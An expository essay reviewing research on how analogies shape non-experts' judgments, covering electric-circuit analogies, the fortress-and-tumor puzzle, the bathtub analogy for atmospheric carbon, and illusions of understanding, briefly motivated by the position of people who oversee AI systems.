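# When analogies help or mislead non-experts judging unfamiliar technology

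## How an analogy produces a judgment

An analogy compares two things, or two systems, and points to ways in which they are alike. It usually helps a person reason about something unfamiliar, called the target, by using something they already know, called the source. When a teacher says that an electric circuit is like a plumbing system, plumbing is the source and the circuit is the target. Teachers use analogies to introduce new subjects, and scientists have long used them to form hypotheses. Advocates use them to persuade, often when addressing people who must decide about a technology they do not understand.

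Jurors weighing medical evidence and legislators voting on a new kind of reactor seldom have the training to follow a full technical account. An expert tells them what the thing is like, and they reason from the comparison. They are overseers, meaning people who must approve, reject or limit a technology, or the output of an AI system, without being expert in it. People who supervise AI systems will increasingly be in this position, because a system more capable than the person checking it can produce a proof, a program or a research plan that the person cannot examine step by step. The person has to rely on a description, often one written by the same AI system. Such descriptions will probably contain many comparisons with familiar things, because these are short and easy to follow.

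In December 2002, a US judge ordered Microsoft to include Sun Microsystems' version of the Java software with its Windows operating system, and people argued about the order online. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) quotes several of them. One opponent asked whether every six-pack of Coke should now include a can of Pepsi. A supporter answered that if Ford had a monopoly on cars, nobody would let it sell them with only Ford radios and tires. A reader who knew nothing about operating systems could form a firm opinion from either comparison, but the two opinions would be opposite because only the Ford comparison includes a monopoly.

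### The steps of analogical reasoning

Gentner and Smith divide analogical reasoning into retrieval, mapping and evaluation. In retrieval, a present problem (the target) reminds a person of an earlier situation (the source). In mapping, the person matches the parts of the two situations, then carries further facts over from the source to the target. In evaluation, the person judges whether the results hold. An overseer who receives a ready-made analogy skips retrieval, because someone else has picked the source. This may help, since people are bad at finding useful sources, but the person who picked the source has also decided much of what the overseer will think about.

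The standard account of mapping is structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner set out in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). It distinguishes attributes, which belong to one object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between two or more (the sun attracts the planets). *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (Gentner and Gentner, 1983) illustrates the distinction with the old comparison of the hydrogen atom to the solar system, in which the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electron to a planet. A listener who understands the comparison carries over the relations (the nucleus attracts the electron, and the electron goes round it) but not the attributes, such as the sun's yellow color.

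Not every relation carries over, though. The sun is more massive than the planets and also hotter, and these two relations have the same form, but people carry over only the first. The theory explains this by systematicity, a preference for relations that belong to a connected system, above all a causal one. Mass belongs to such a system because the gravitational force between two bodies is F = Gmm′/R², where m and m′ are their masses, R is the distance between them and G is a constant. The electrical force in the atom follows the same pattern, with charges in place of masses, and temperature appears in neither equation.

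Once the two systems line up, the listener draws inferences by finding something in the source that has no counterpart yet in the target and supplying one. For instance, a person who hears that carbon dioxide fills the atmosphere as water fills a bathtub will conclude that the level keeps rising while the inflow exceeds the outflow. A carried-over inference is a conclusion about the target that a person draws only because it holds for the source. It may be true or false, and the person reaches it the same way in either case.

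Only evaluation is left to catch the false inferences. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) lists three criteria: the correspondences must be consistent, the inferences must not contradict what the person already knows about the target, and, if the person has a goal, the inferences should be relevant to it. Only the second has much to do with whether an inference is true, and it is the one a non-expert overseer is least able to apply. A physicist can reject a bad inference about the atom because she already knows about atoms, but a newcomer has little to check it against, so a false inference that fits the pattern well will pass.

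The philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies in two columns, one for each thing compared, and sorted what is known and unknown about them using terms that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) applies her method to the philosopher Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets, which can be illustrated by comparing Earth with Mars. Both planets orbit the sun, have at least one moon, turn on an axis and are subject to gravity. These known similarities are the positive analogy. The known differences, which now include Mars's cold and thin air, are the negative analogy, and each one is a disanalogy. The neutral analogy is everything true of Earth for which nobody yet knows whether Mars has a counterpart. For Reid this included life, and he inferred that Mars might have it too.

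People draw new conclusions from the neutral part of an analogy, since they already know whether the other features carry over. Which features are neutral depends on who is judging. An expert may know that a feature of the source is missing from the target, but unless the expert mentions this, the feature remains neutral for the overseer, who may carry it over.

Counting similarities does not separate good analogical arguments from bad ones. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noted that "has the same color as", among swans, shares its logical properties with "is congruent with", among line segments. Yet nobody would infer that congruent lines tend to turn up in groups because swans of one color do. For Hesse, the shared features must include observable ones and must be causally connected, in the source, to the feature being inferred. The target must also not lack any essential property or cause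 found in the source.

The causal condition is the useful one for an overseer, but it is disputed. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them its color, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so Franklin inferred that it would also attract lightning. He was right, though he had no causal account linking the twelve features to this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a sign that Hesse's condition is too strict, and adds that nobody has ever formulated an acceptable general rule for valid analogical inference. Franklin, however, wanted a reason to run a test, and ended his list with "Let the experiment be made," whereas a jury has to reach its verdict without a test.

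### Water, crowds and electric circuits

Gentner and Gentner tested whether people reason from the source of an analogy or only borrow its words. They chose electricity because two common analogies for it lead to different predictions. Some people picture current as water in pipes, while others picture a crowd moving through passages.

The simplest circuit has one battery and one resistor, a component that impedes the current. The battery supplies a voltage V, somewhat like pressure, and the resistor has a resistance R. The current, the amount of electricity passing a point each second, is I = V/R. A second, identical battery or resistor can be added in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side), which gives four simple variations.

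| Addition to the circuit | Effect on the current | Picture that makes the answer easy |
|---|---|---|
| Second battery in series | Doubles | Two reservoirs, one on top of the other |
| Second battery in parallel | Stays the same | Two reservoirs side by side |
| Second resistor in series | Halves | Two gates, one after the other |
| Second resistor in parallel | Doubles | Two gates side by side |

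Most beginners start with a rough rule that more force means more flow and more drag means less. It gives the right direction for both series circuits but the wrong answer for both parallel ones, so the parallel circuits are where a good analogy can help.

In the water analogy, a battery corresponds to a reservoir, and water leaves the bottom at a pressure that depends on the height of the water above. Stacking one reservoir on another doubles the height, so the pressure and the flow double too. Placing them side by side doubles the amount of water but not the height, so the pressure and flow stay the same and the water lasts longer. Batteries behave the same way. The crowd analogy helps little with batteries because it is hard to say what in a crowd would correspond to one.

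For resistors, the advantage switches to the crowd analogy. If a resistor is a gate, two gates in a row slow everybody down, while two side by side let twice as many people through. People who picture water tend to see two narrow pipes as two obstacles, so they predict less current however the pipes are arranged. One person Gentner and Gentner interviewed made this mistake, but quickly got the right answer when the experimenter suggested picturing a crowd instead.

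Two narrow pipes side by side carry more water than one, and the law for pressure and flow in a pipe has the same mathematical form as the law for voltage and current. An expert who chose the plumbing analogy because the equations match would have chosen correctly, but could still leave a listener with the wrong answer, because the listener reasons from his own beliefs about water, which may be mistaken.

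In their first experiment, Gentner and Gentner tested 36 high school and college students who knew little physics. The students said whether the current in each of the four circuits would be greater than, equal to or less than in the simple one, then described how they had pictured electricity. Seven had pictured a flowing fluid throughout and also answered two questions about water correctly. Eight had pictured moving objects throughout. The fluid group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the moving-objects group did better on resistors. The pattern was statistically significant, but it is weak evidence on its own because it comes from only fifteen people, who had formed their pictures before the experiment.

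In the second experiment, researchers assigned the pictures to the students. Eighteen students read Ohm's law, the equation above, along with a one-page model. Two versions of the model described water, driven by a reservoir or by a pump, and the third described a crowd of mice running through gates, urged on by a loudspeaker. On parallel resistors, 93% of the mouse group's answers put the current at least as high as with one resistor, compared with 63% for the two water groups combined. This scoring was generous because it counted "equal" as correct, although the true answer is "greater". On a second task that accepted only "greater", the figures were 71% for the mice, 50% for the pump and 40% for the reservoir, but with such small groups, chance could explain the difference.

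The prediction about batteries failed. Students who had learned the reservoir model said correctly that a second battery in parallel leaves the voltage unchanged only 40% of the time, no better than the mouse group at 64%. Gentner and Gentner then checked what the students knew about the sources of the analogies. The reservoir group scored 35% on the corresponding questions about water. They did not understand that reservoirs side by side give no extra pressure, so they could not apply that fact to batteries. This explanation is sensible but incomplete, because the mouse group scored only 32% on the questions about mice, yet 86% of its members got the parallel batteries right on the second task.

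The two experiments are fair evidence that the choice of source changes the conclusions people reach, but they don't show whether either analogy helped overall. Every student in the second experiment received an analogy, and none received Ohm's law with only a literal explanation. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the mouse group's success a literal explanation of parallel resistors would have produced.

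### The fortress and the tumor

Another experiment, in *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980), measured how much an analogy can help and how easily people overlook one. It used a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumor. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumor will also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays will harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force but let small groups pass, so the general divides his army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive at the same time.

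Eight percent of the students who saw only the puzzle found the converging-rays solution, compared with 76% of those who read the fortress story and were told it might help. In a later experiment, students memorized the fortress story and two unrelated stories, as if for a memory test, before they saw the puzzle. Eleven of 12 students (92%) solved it with a hint that one of the stories might be useful, and 3 of 15 (20%) solved it without the hint. When students memorized only the fortress story, 43% solved the puzzle without a hint, and the total rose to 76% after the hint. Gentner and Smith give rounded overall figures of 10% with no story, 30% with a story, and 90% with a story and a hint.

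The gap arose because tumors do not remind people of fortresses. Students with and without the hint remembered the story equally well, so forgetting does not explain it. What comes to mind depends far more on surface likeness, a resemblance in appearance or single features, than on shared cause and effect. Gentner's 2025 overview describes a study by Trench and Minervino in which people had to argue a point by analogy and could draw on popular films they had seen. Seventy percent used the film when the situation resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when only the underlying pattern matched.

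An overseer hardly ever faces this difficulty, because the expert who offers the analogy also gives the hint, by saying that the target is like the source. Judging by Gick and Holyoak's figures, that should make the analogy very effective. But they also found that students who read the fortress story offered fewer other ideas, an average of 1.17 compared with 2.12 for students who had read nothing. Only 2% of those who read the story proposed protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28% of those who hadn't. Having fewer ideas hardly matters for a puzzle with one good solution, but it could matter a great deal to someone whose job is to think of dangers that nobody has mentioned.

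People can transfer a bad idea from a misleading analogy in the same way they transfer a good idea from a helpful one. In a further experiment, students had to solve the general's problem for themselves, and 24 of them suggested sending small groups down a single road one after another. Ten of these (42%) then proposed spreading the rays out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21 (14%). This doesn't solve the puzzle, because the tumor and the healthy tissue still receive the same treatment. The students were told to write down every idea, even ones they rejected, so some of the ten may not have believed it would work.

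### Having to give reasons

Judges write opinions, and regulators publish the reasons for their decisions. Having to explain a decision might expose a weak analogy. Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999) tested this in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy* with 72 students and then another 128.

The students read pairs of short stories and rated how sound the match was, from 1 to 5. In one original story, a hunter with featherless arrows shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. A true analogy replaces the hawk with a small country that makes superb computers and the hunter with a hostile neighbor, but keeps the chain of events. A surface match keeps a bird and a hunter but changes what happens. An eagle first gives the hunter her feathers in return for the promise, and he then shoots her with an arrow made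 from them. Before rating, some students wrote their reasons. Others did a crossword puzzle or, in the second experiment, went straight to the rating.

Writing down reasons raised the average rating from 3.4 to 3.8 in the first experiment and from 3.4 to 3.7 in the second. In the second experiment, most of the rise came from surface matches, which went from about 2.9 to 3.5, while true analogies stayed at about 3.9. Writing reasons made people slightly worse at telling the two apart, though in the first experiment the difference could have been due to chance. Neither experiment showed any sign that writing reasons helped them do this.

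The students' written reasons suggest why. In the first experiment, each student listed about 46 similarities and only 7 differences across twelve pairs of stories. Most of the similarities were single events, such as an attack on a bird. Students mentioned the shared chain of events much less often, and about three quarters of those mentions were vague remarks that the themes were the same. Of these vague remarks, 42% in the first experiment and 33% in the second were about pairs that shared no such chain. Sieck and colleagues argue that people write down what is easy to put into words, then give it more weight because they wrote it down. Students who only wrote out the first story from memory also gave higher ratings, which fits the claim that writing something down gives it more weight.

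The participants were students rating fables, with the full text of both stories in front of them. An overseer has less information, because one side of the comparison is a technology they don't know. Neither experiment required participants to list the differences. Whether that would have helped is an open question, but it is the obvious thing to ask of a court or agency that relies on a comparison.

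### Understanding, calibration and the decision

Any analogy that an expert offers an overseer can be tested in three ways. The first test is whether the overseer understands the target well enough to answer new questions about it correctly, and does so better than after a literal explanation of the same point. People's own rating of how well they have understood, called their judgment of understanding, can't replace these questions. The second test is calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches their performance. The third is whether the overseer makes the right decision. This test matters most, but it is usually the hardest to run because it requires knowing what the right decision was.

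An analogy can improve understanding and raise confidence while worsening calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. Suppose a building inspector answers ten questions about electric circuits, gets five right, and expects to have got five right. The inspector knows little about circuits but is perfectly calibrated. Someone then explains circuits by comparing them to plumbing. Now the inspector gets seven right but expects to have got nine, because an easy comparison can raise confidence faster than knowledge.

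Suppose also that the remaining mistakes are about resistors in parallel, and that the inspector's actual task is to decide whether it is safe to plug a second heater into a circuit already near its limit. Two heaters on one supply are two resistors in parallel. The inspector thinks of two narrow pipes, concludes that the current will fall, and approves. The current doubles and the wiring overheats. Without the analogy, the inspector would have been unsure and might have called an electrician.

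An analogy can also improve a decision without improving understanding. A worker who hears that a fallen power line is like a venomous snake will stay away from it without learning anything about electricity. Calibration can also improve on its own. If the inspector had heard the analogy with a crowd and gates as well as the one with pipes, the two would have led to different predictions about the second heater. The inspector might still not have known which to believe, but would have had a reason to ask.

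## The atmosphere as a bathtub

The amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rises whenever more goes in than comes out, so it can keep rising for decades after emissions stop growing, and even while they fall. Many people expect it to stop rising as soon as emissions do. A voter who makes this mistake will think a modest policy is enough. The usual way to correct it is to compare the atmosphere to a bathtub.

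Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, found the mistake among graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The students read material from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, with graphs of past trends. They then had to work out what emissions would have to do if the level of carbon dioxide changed gradually and settled by 2100. Emissions were about twice removals at the time, so for the level to settle, they had to fall until the two were equal. According to Guy, Kashima and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub*, 70% of the participants drew emissions staying level or rising.

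*Correct Me if I'm Wrong* (Xie, Hurlstone and Walker, 2018) reports that between 6% and 44% of people answer this task correctly across repeated studies. A common error is pattern matching, where people see the carbon dioxide level rise and then flatten, and draw a line of the same shape for emissions, ignoring removals. In one version of the task, the level settles at 400 parts per million, which the real atmosphere has since passed.

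### The tap and the drain

In the analogy, the tap stands for emissions, the drain for the carbon that the ocean and land take up, and the water level for the carbon in the air. Almost everyone knows that a tub keeps filling while the tap runs faster than the drain, even after somebody turns the tap down a little. The listener should infer that carbon in the air also keeps rising while emissions exceed uptake, even after emissions fall a little.

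*Global Carbon Budget 2026* (Friedlingstein et al., 2026) estimates that human activity emitted 11.7 billion metric tons of carbon in 2025, counting only the carbon in the carbon dioxide. The ocean took up 3.2 billion tons and the land 3.6 billion, so the drain removed 6.8 billion. The table shows what would happen if emissions fell and uptake stayed the same.

| | Emissions | Uptake | Yearly change in the air |
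|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 11.7 | 6.8 | +4.9 |
| After a 20% cut | 9.4 | 6.8 | +2.6 |
| After a 42% cut | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0 |

(The measured rise in 2025 was 4.4 billion tons rather than 4.9. The difference reflects errors in the estimates and gaps in what scientists know about the carbon cycle.)

A 20% cut in emissions would be an enormous political achievement, but the level would still rise by about 1.2 parts per million every year, roughly half as fast as before. Someone who assumes the level follows the same pattern as emissions would expect it to fall.

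### Whether the bathtub helps

Guy and colleagues thought the original task was unnecessarily hard because it included five graphs when one was enough. In their simpler version, 7.8 billion tons of carbon enter the atmosphere each year and 3.1 billion leave. Participants marked, on a scale from 0 to 10, the emissions that would stabilize the atmospheric carbon level by 2030, and the correct answer was 3.1.

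Some participants first read a story about a bathtub. An industrial accident has contaminated the water supply, and the council advises residents to flush their pipes by running the bath. The reader turns the tap on full, leaves, and returns to find the tub nearly overflowing with toxic water. Turning the tap down a little only slows the rise. Turning it down much further lets the level fall to about half, and the reader then adjusts the tap until inflow equals outflow. After the story, participants read a plain account of how carbon builds up in the atmosphere and matched its parts to those of the story.

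The first experiment involved 100 students at an Australian university. Half of them got the two rates in a sentence and half in a line graph. These were their average answers:

| | Rates in a sentence | Rates in a graph |
|---|---|---|
| With the bathtub | 3.92 | 6.13 |
| Without the bathtub | 5.34 | 5.18 |

When the rates were given in a sentence, the bathtub brought the average much closer to 3.1. With a graph, the benefit disappeared. The average was a little higher with the bathtub than without it, though chance could explain that difference. People who see a graph of past emissions probably tend to continue the line, and the analogy did not prevent this. Even in the best group, only 17% gave exactly 3.1, and none of the students who had both the bathtub and the graph did.

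The second experiment repeated this with 335 members of the Australian public. Those who read about the bathtub averaged 5.09 and the rest 5.83, a smaller gain than in the first experiment and one that only just reached statistical significance. The format mattered more, with averages of 4.86 for people who saw a sentence and 6.06 for people who saw a graph. Among those who had read about the bathtub, 11% of the sentence group and none of the graph group gave the exact answer.

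The results also seemed to vary with education, although the evidence was marginal. Participants who had finished school but not gone to university behaved like the students in the first experiment. After reading about the bathtub, they averaged 3.88 with a sentence and 5.96 with a graph. For university-educated participants, only the format made a clear difference. Guy and colleagues suggest that this group may already have known more about emission targets. The 37 people who had not finished school showed no measurable benefit, but the group was too small to rule one out. The text, written at about a ninth-grade reading level, may also have been too hard for them.

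Neither experiment isolates the effect of the bathtub comparison. The bathtub story came with a literal explanation of carbon accumulation, and the paper describes no group that read only the literal explanation. Some of the gain, perhaps most of it, could have come from that explanation or from the extra time people spent thinking about the problem.

### Wanting action without understanding

Guy and colleagues also asked participants what should be done about climate change. The options were to act now at significant cost, to deal with the problem gradually through cheap measures, or to avoid costly steps until the problem is certain. Among the students, 81% of those who had read about the bathtub chose to act now, compared with 52% of the others.

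The students who wanted action now did no better on the task than those who preferred to go gradually (their average answers were 5.17 and 5.10), so something in the materials other than an understanding of accumulation must have moved them. The story has an invisible poison, a bad smell and a flood prevented at the last moment, any of which might make a person feel that delay is dangerous.

The public showed no such general shift toward action. Among people who had not finished school, support for acting now was lower with the bathtub analogy than without it (12% versus 35%), and support for avoiding costly steps was higher (41% versus 6%). Each group had only about 17 people, so this result could easily fail to repeat. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an analogy that moves students toward a policy will move everyone the same way.

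Raimi, Stern and Maki (2017), in *The Promise and Limitations of Using Analogies to Improve Decision-Relevant Understanding*, had a fairer comparison group, which read about climate change in a passage without analogies. Three other groups read analogies other than the bathtub, each meant to help people decide under uncertainty. One likened climate change to a disease, with the reader as the patient's guardian. Another likened preparing for it to protecting a house from fire and flood, and the third put the reader on the jury in a trial.

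The researchers recruited 400 American adults online and kept the 353 who could say afterward what the passage had compared climate change to. Readers rated all three analogies more helpful than the plain text, and the disease analogy did best, by about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. None of the analogies significantly improved scores on a test of what causes climate change. But conservatives who read the disease analogy agreed more strongly that humans are changing the climate and that disasters could be worse than any before. Conservatives and moderates who read the trial analogy agreed less with the true statement that the timing and place of serious damage are hard to predict. The analogy may have made the science seem more settled than it is, because trials end in a verdict.

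Six months later Raimi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 190 people, using only the disease analogy and the plain text. Readers again found the analogy more helpful than the plain text, by about 0.7 of a point, but again learned no more from it. The shifts among conservatives almost vanished. The analogy also did not change support for a fuel tax, an international treaty or any other policy on the list. Pooling the two experiments gave small average effects on belief, none clearly different from zero.

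The disease analogy therefore reliably raised people's ratings of how much a passage had helped them, across the political spectrum, but did not raise their scores. The evidence for the bathtub analogy is better, perhaps because its purpose is much narrower. It corrects one specific error about quantities, and ordinary people already know the right answer for a tub. The disease analogy doesn't explain anything about the climate as exactly.

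Even so, an analogy with the right parts can fail. Guy and colleagues describe an experiment by Moxnes and Saysel, published in 2009, in which people estimated the emissions needed to stabilize carbon dioxide. One group pictured a balloon that takes in air through one hole and loses it through another. The balloon matches the atmosphere as well as the bathtub does, but this group overestimated more than any other. The group that did best worked out how to keep an air mattress steady for children to play on. Its problem never mentioned carbon dioxide, so its success doesn't show that people would apply the lesson to the atmosphere.

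### Letters from California

In a newspaper column, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1990) used a bathtub analogy to answer John Sununu, President George H. W. Bush's chief of staff, who had called human emissions trivial next to natural ones. She asked readers to imagine a half-full tub with 110 gallons a minute flowing in and 110 flowing out. If the inflow increases by five gallons a minute, the water will rise until it overflows.

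Readers in California wrote to say that this was wrong. One pointed out that the water in a real tub rises to a new height and stays there. They had a point, because deeper water presses harder on the drain, so more flows out. The physicist Evangelista Torricelli had worked out by 1643 that the speed at which water leaves a hole increases with the square root of the depth above it. If a half-full tub drains at 110 gallons a minute while the tap adds 115, the outflow will match the tap when the water is (115/110)² = 1.09 times as deep, so the level rises by 9% and stops. For a tub with a simple hole in the bottom, the tap would have to run at about 156 gallons a minute before the water reached the rim.

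In the experiments on electric circuits, students who learned the reservoir model made mistakes because they knew too little about water. Meadows's critics knew more about water than she had expected, and they used it to draw a reassuring conclusion about the atmosphere that didn't follow. The water level in a tub does stabilize with five extra gallons, but we can't infer from this whether the amount of carbon in the air will stabilize with five billion extra tons.

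In her reply, Meadows conceded the physics and turned to the atmosphere. It has its own feedback, because more carbon dioxide dissolves in the ocean as the level in the air rises. She said the ocean was removing about half of the excess. Meanwhile, people were narrowing another drain by destroying plant cover and opening the tap by burning more fuel. The argument about tubs could not settle the matter, but it did not need to, because scientists had measured the carbon dioxide level directly. It had risen from 270 parts per million to 355 in about a century. Friedlingstein and colleagues estimate that it will average 427.7 in 2026.

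The ocean and land remove more carbon now than when Meadows wrote. They took up 58% of human emissions in 2025, when those emissions were about twice the 5 or 6 billion tons she gave. The materials in the Australian experiments, by contrast, described natural removal as "fairly constant", which makes the drain a fixed size. That simplification is useful for correcting the accumulation error, but it hides the fact that the drain has so far widened and that nobody can count on this to continue, both of which an overseer would want to know.

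### Where the tub misleads

Unlike rising water in a bathtub, which doesn't block the drain, carbon dioxide warms the climate and so damages the forests and soils that absorb it. Over the past decade, land and ocean took up about 15% less carbon dioxide than they would have without climate change, according to a study described in Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions to set new record in 2025* (2025). That weakening accounts for about 8% of the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1960. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2025), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, gives the amount as 8 parts per million.

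The drain also changes from year to year. During the El Niño of 2023–24, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that dries out many forests, the land took up much less carbon. The amount in the air grew by 8.0 billion tons in 2024 and by 4.4 billion in 2025, while emissions hardly changed. The land's uptake in 2025 was the highest on record, but another strong El Niño is under way. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) predicts that it will weaken that uptake in 2027. A legislator who watched only the level might wrongly credit a policy for the slower rise in 2025 and wrongly blame one for a faster rise in 2027.

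The ocean is more like a second tub, connected to the first and slowly filling, than like a drain. It absorbs carbon because its surface water has not yet caught up with the level in the air. If that level stopped rising, the water would gradually catch up and absorb less. The 42% cut in the table would therefore stop the rise only temporarily, and emissions would have to keep falling to hold the level steady.

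The tub's rim causes a different problem. Skeptical Science's *Bathtubs and Budgets* (2022) points out that carbon dioxide has no overflow limit, and that every additional amount brings a little more warming. With a bathtub, overflow is obvious and the danger seems to begin when water reaches the floor, so people who picture a rim may decide that everything is fine as long as the level stays below it.

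The toxic-bath story in the Australian experiments makes this worse, because the reader comes back late, turns the tap down and soon has the tub half empty. This suggests that people can wait for harm to appear and then quickly undo it, a belief Sterman and Booth Sweeney had warned against. If all human emissions stopped tomorrow, and land and ocean kept absorbing 6.8 billion tons a year, atmospheric carbon dioxide would take about 46 years to return to its preindustrial level. In reality, uptake would slow as the level fell, and part of the excess would remain for many thousands of years. Guy and colleagues did not ask participants how quickly the damage could be reversed, so nobody knows whether they learned this error from the story while it corrected the other one.

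### Adding a second analogy

Rand Spiro and colleagues proposed a remedy for this kind of problem in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (1989). They had traced some of medical students' misconceptions to analogies that had helped at first. For example, a muscle fiber resembles a rowing crew in that many small parts pull in the same direction. But unlike rowers, the parts of a muscle fiber do not pull in unison. A muscle also shortens, whereas a crew moves a boat along. A turnbuckle, a threaded sleeve that draws two rods together, is a better analogy for the shortening. Spiro and colleagues recommended teaching several analogies as a set, each chosen to correct what another gets wrong or leaves out, and teaching students when to use each one.

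The bathtub analogy might be paired with a bottle of soda. Soda goes flat faster when it is warm because warm water holds less carbon dioxide, and a warmer ocean absorbs less for the same reason. A listener who knew both comparisons would have a reason to doubt that the drain will always keep up. The soda comparison doesn't cover forests, though, where most of the drain's weakening has occurred, so explaining them would take a third analogy or a plain sentence.

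There is little evidence for using a second analogy to correct the first. Spiro and colleagues argued for it mainly from examples. In the circuit study, one person got the right answer after switching from pipes to a crowd, which is encouraging but comes from a single interview. In the climate experiments by Guy, Raimi, Moxnes and their respective colleagues, no group received two analogies designed to correct each other. Two analogies also take longer to learn than one, and a person who forgets which applies where may be no better off. Stating where the analogy fails ("unlike a bathtub drain, this one can narrow as the level rises") would be quicker, and ought to be the first alternative researchers test against a second analogy.

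There is better evidence for discussion than for analogies as a way to correct the accumulation error. Xie and colleagues asked 141 university staff and students which of four graphs of emissions would stabilize carbon dioxide. Some then reconsidered alone for ten minutes, while others discussed the question in an anonymous chatroom, in pairs or groups of four, and had to agree on an answer. Success rose markedly after group discussion, whereas analogies had produced only minor improvements in earlier studies. People in the groups exposed the flaws in each other's reasoning. The task suits discussion unusually well because it has one right answer, and anyone who sees it can prove it to the rest. Discussion is less likely to reveal where the analogy fails, such as the fact that a tub has a rim and the atmosphere doesn't, unless someone in the group already knows.

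## Geology textbooks and quantum computers: understanding and the feeling of it

People who read the disease analogy for climate change rated it more helpful than plain text, but they learned no more from it. Overseers are seldom tested on what they have read, so when they decide whether to vote, ask another question or call in an expert, they usually have to rely on their feeling of having understood. If analogies strengthen that feeling without adding knowledge, they worsen calibration, even when everything in them is true.

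Most of the evidence comes from students reading science textbooks, but two recent experiments tested the wider public. The results conflict, partly because the studies differed in what people rated and when.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people think they know how a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how their participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, work. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

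People rated their understanding lower after trying to write an explanation. Their ratings fell further after the question, according to *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?* (Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley, 2025). People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, movie plots or how to cook pasta. Someone who can't name a capital usually notices at once, but a person who uses a zipper every day and can picture its teeth may never find out how much of the mechanism they don't understand. People were more overconfident about objects with visible parts, perhaps because it is easy to imagine the parts moving.

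Some of the illusion may come from how people interpret the question. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that people were rating their knowledge of what a thing does, and found that the ratings became more accurate when they directed people to think about the physical process instead. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. That person wants to know how to operate the speaker, not how radio waves work. A legislator who says she understands a technology may likewise mean only that she knows what it is for.

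The source of an analogy is often something people understand less well than they think. Textbooks compare the slow sinking and rising of the Earth's crust to a boat taking on and unloading cargo. Everyone can picture the boat, but far fewer people could explain why it settles at a particular depth. Similarly, the students who learned about circuits from reservoirs knew too little about water. An analogy can therefore make people confident that they understand the target when they don't understand even the source well enough to justify that confidence.

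### Two measures of calibration

Suppose Ana and Ben each read five texts and predict how many of five questions about each text they will get right. They make the same predictions, then take the tests.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both predict | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ana scores | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben scores | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Ana is overconfident by one question on every text. Ben's average overconfidence is zero, since his predictions and scores both add up to 15. But Ana knows which texts she understood best, and Ben has the order exactly backward. If each of them can ask an expert about one text, both will choose Text 5. Ana needs the help, while Ben already understands that text perfectly.

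The average gap between prediction and score doesn't capture this difference, so researchers also compute a correlation within each person. If p is a person's prediction for a text, s is the score on it, and p̄ and s̄ are that person's averages, then

r = Σ(p − p̄)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(p − p̄)² · Σ(s − s̄)²]

Ana's r is +1 and Ben's is −1. Adding one to all of a person's predictions leaves r unchanged, so r measures only whether people can tell which texts they understood better than others. *When Analogies Harm* (Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues, 2018) puts the usual r for science texts at about 0.27, which is poor. If a person makes the same prediction for every text, r is undefined, and the researchers had to drop such people from their experiments.

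### A sentence and a chapter

Griffin, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Analogies in Geology Textbooks May Create Illusions of Understanding*, took 28 analogies from geology textbooks. They asked 76 students how familiar they were with the everyday things in the analogies, such as blankets and floating ice cubes, then showed each student 28 sentences about geology. Half of the students saw the sentences with the analogies and half without. Students rated how well they expected to understand a short text about each concept on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.24 with the analogy and 2.62 without it. Students who saw the analogies also rated the geology itself as more familiar (2.90 against 2.03), although the analogies had told them very little about it.

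Students who knew the everyday objects better also expected to understand the geology better, but this link was clear only among those who saw the analogies. Textbook authors sometimes misjudge what is familiar to students. Most students gave the lowest possible familiarity rating to using a giant rasp and to adding ballast to a submarine.

Griffin and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with 61 students and 37 statements. One statement explained that magma rises through solid rock because it is less dense, and half of the students also read that oil rises above vinegar in the same way. The analogies raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.45, with increases on all six topics, from glaciers to earthquakes. No statement received a lower average rating with its analogy than without it. Ratings rose even though the analogies made the statements harder to read and about nine words longer, which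 would normally lower ratings.

The students rated how likely they were to understand a text they hadn't seen. They never read the text or took a test, so this experiment can't show that their optimism was wrong. A student might reasonably expect a book that mentions salad dressing to be easier than one that doesn't.

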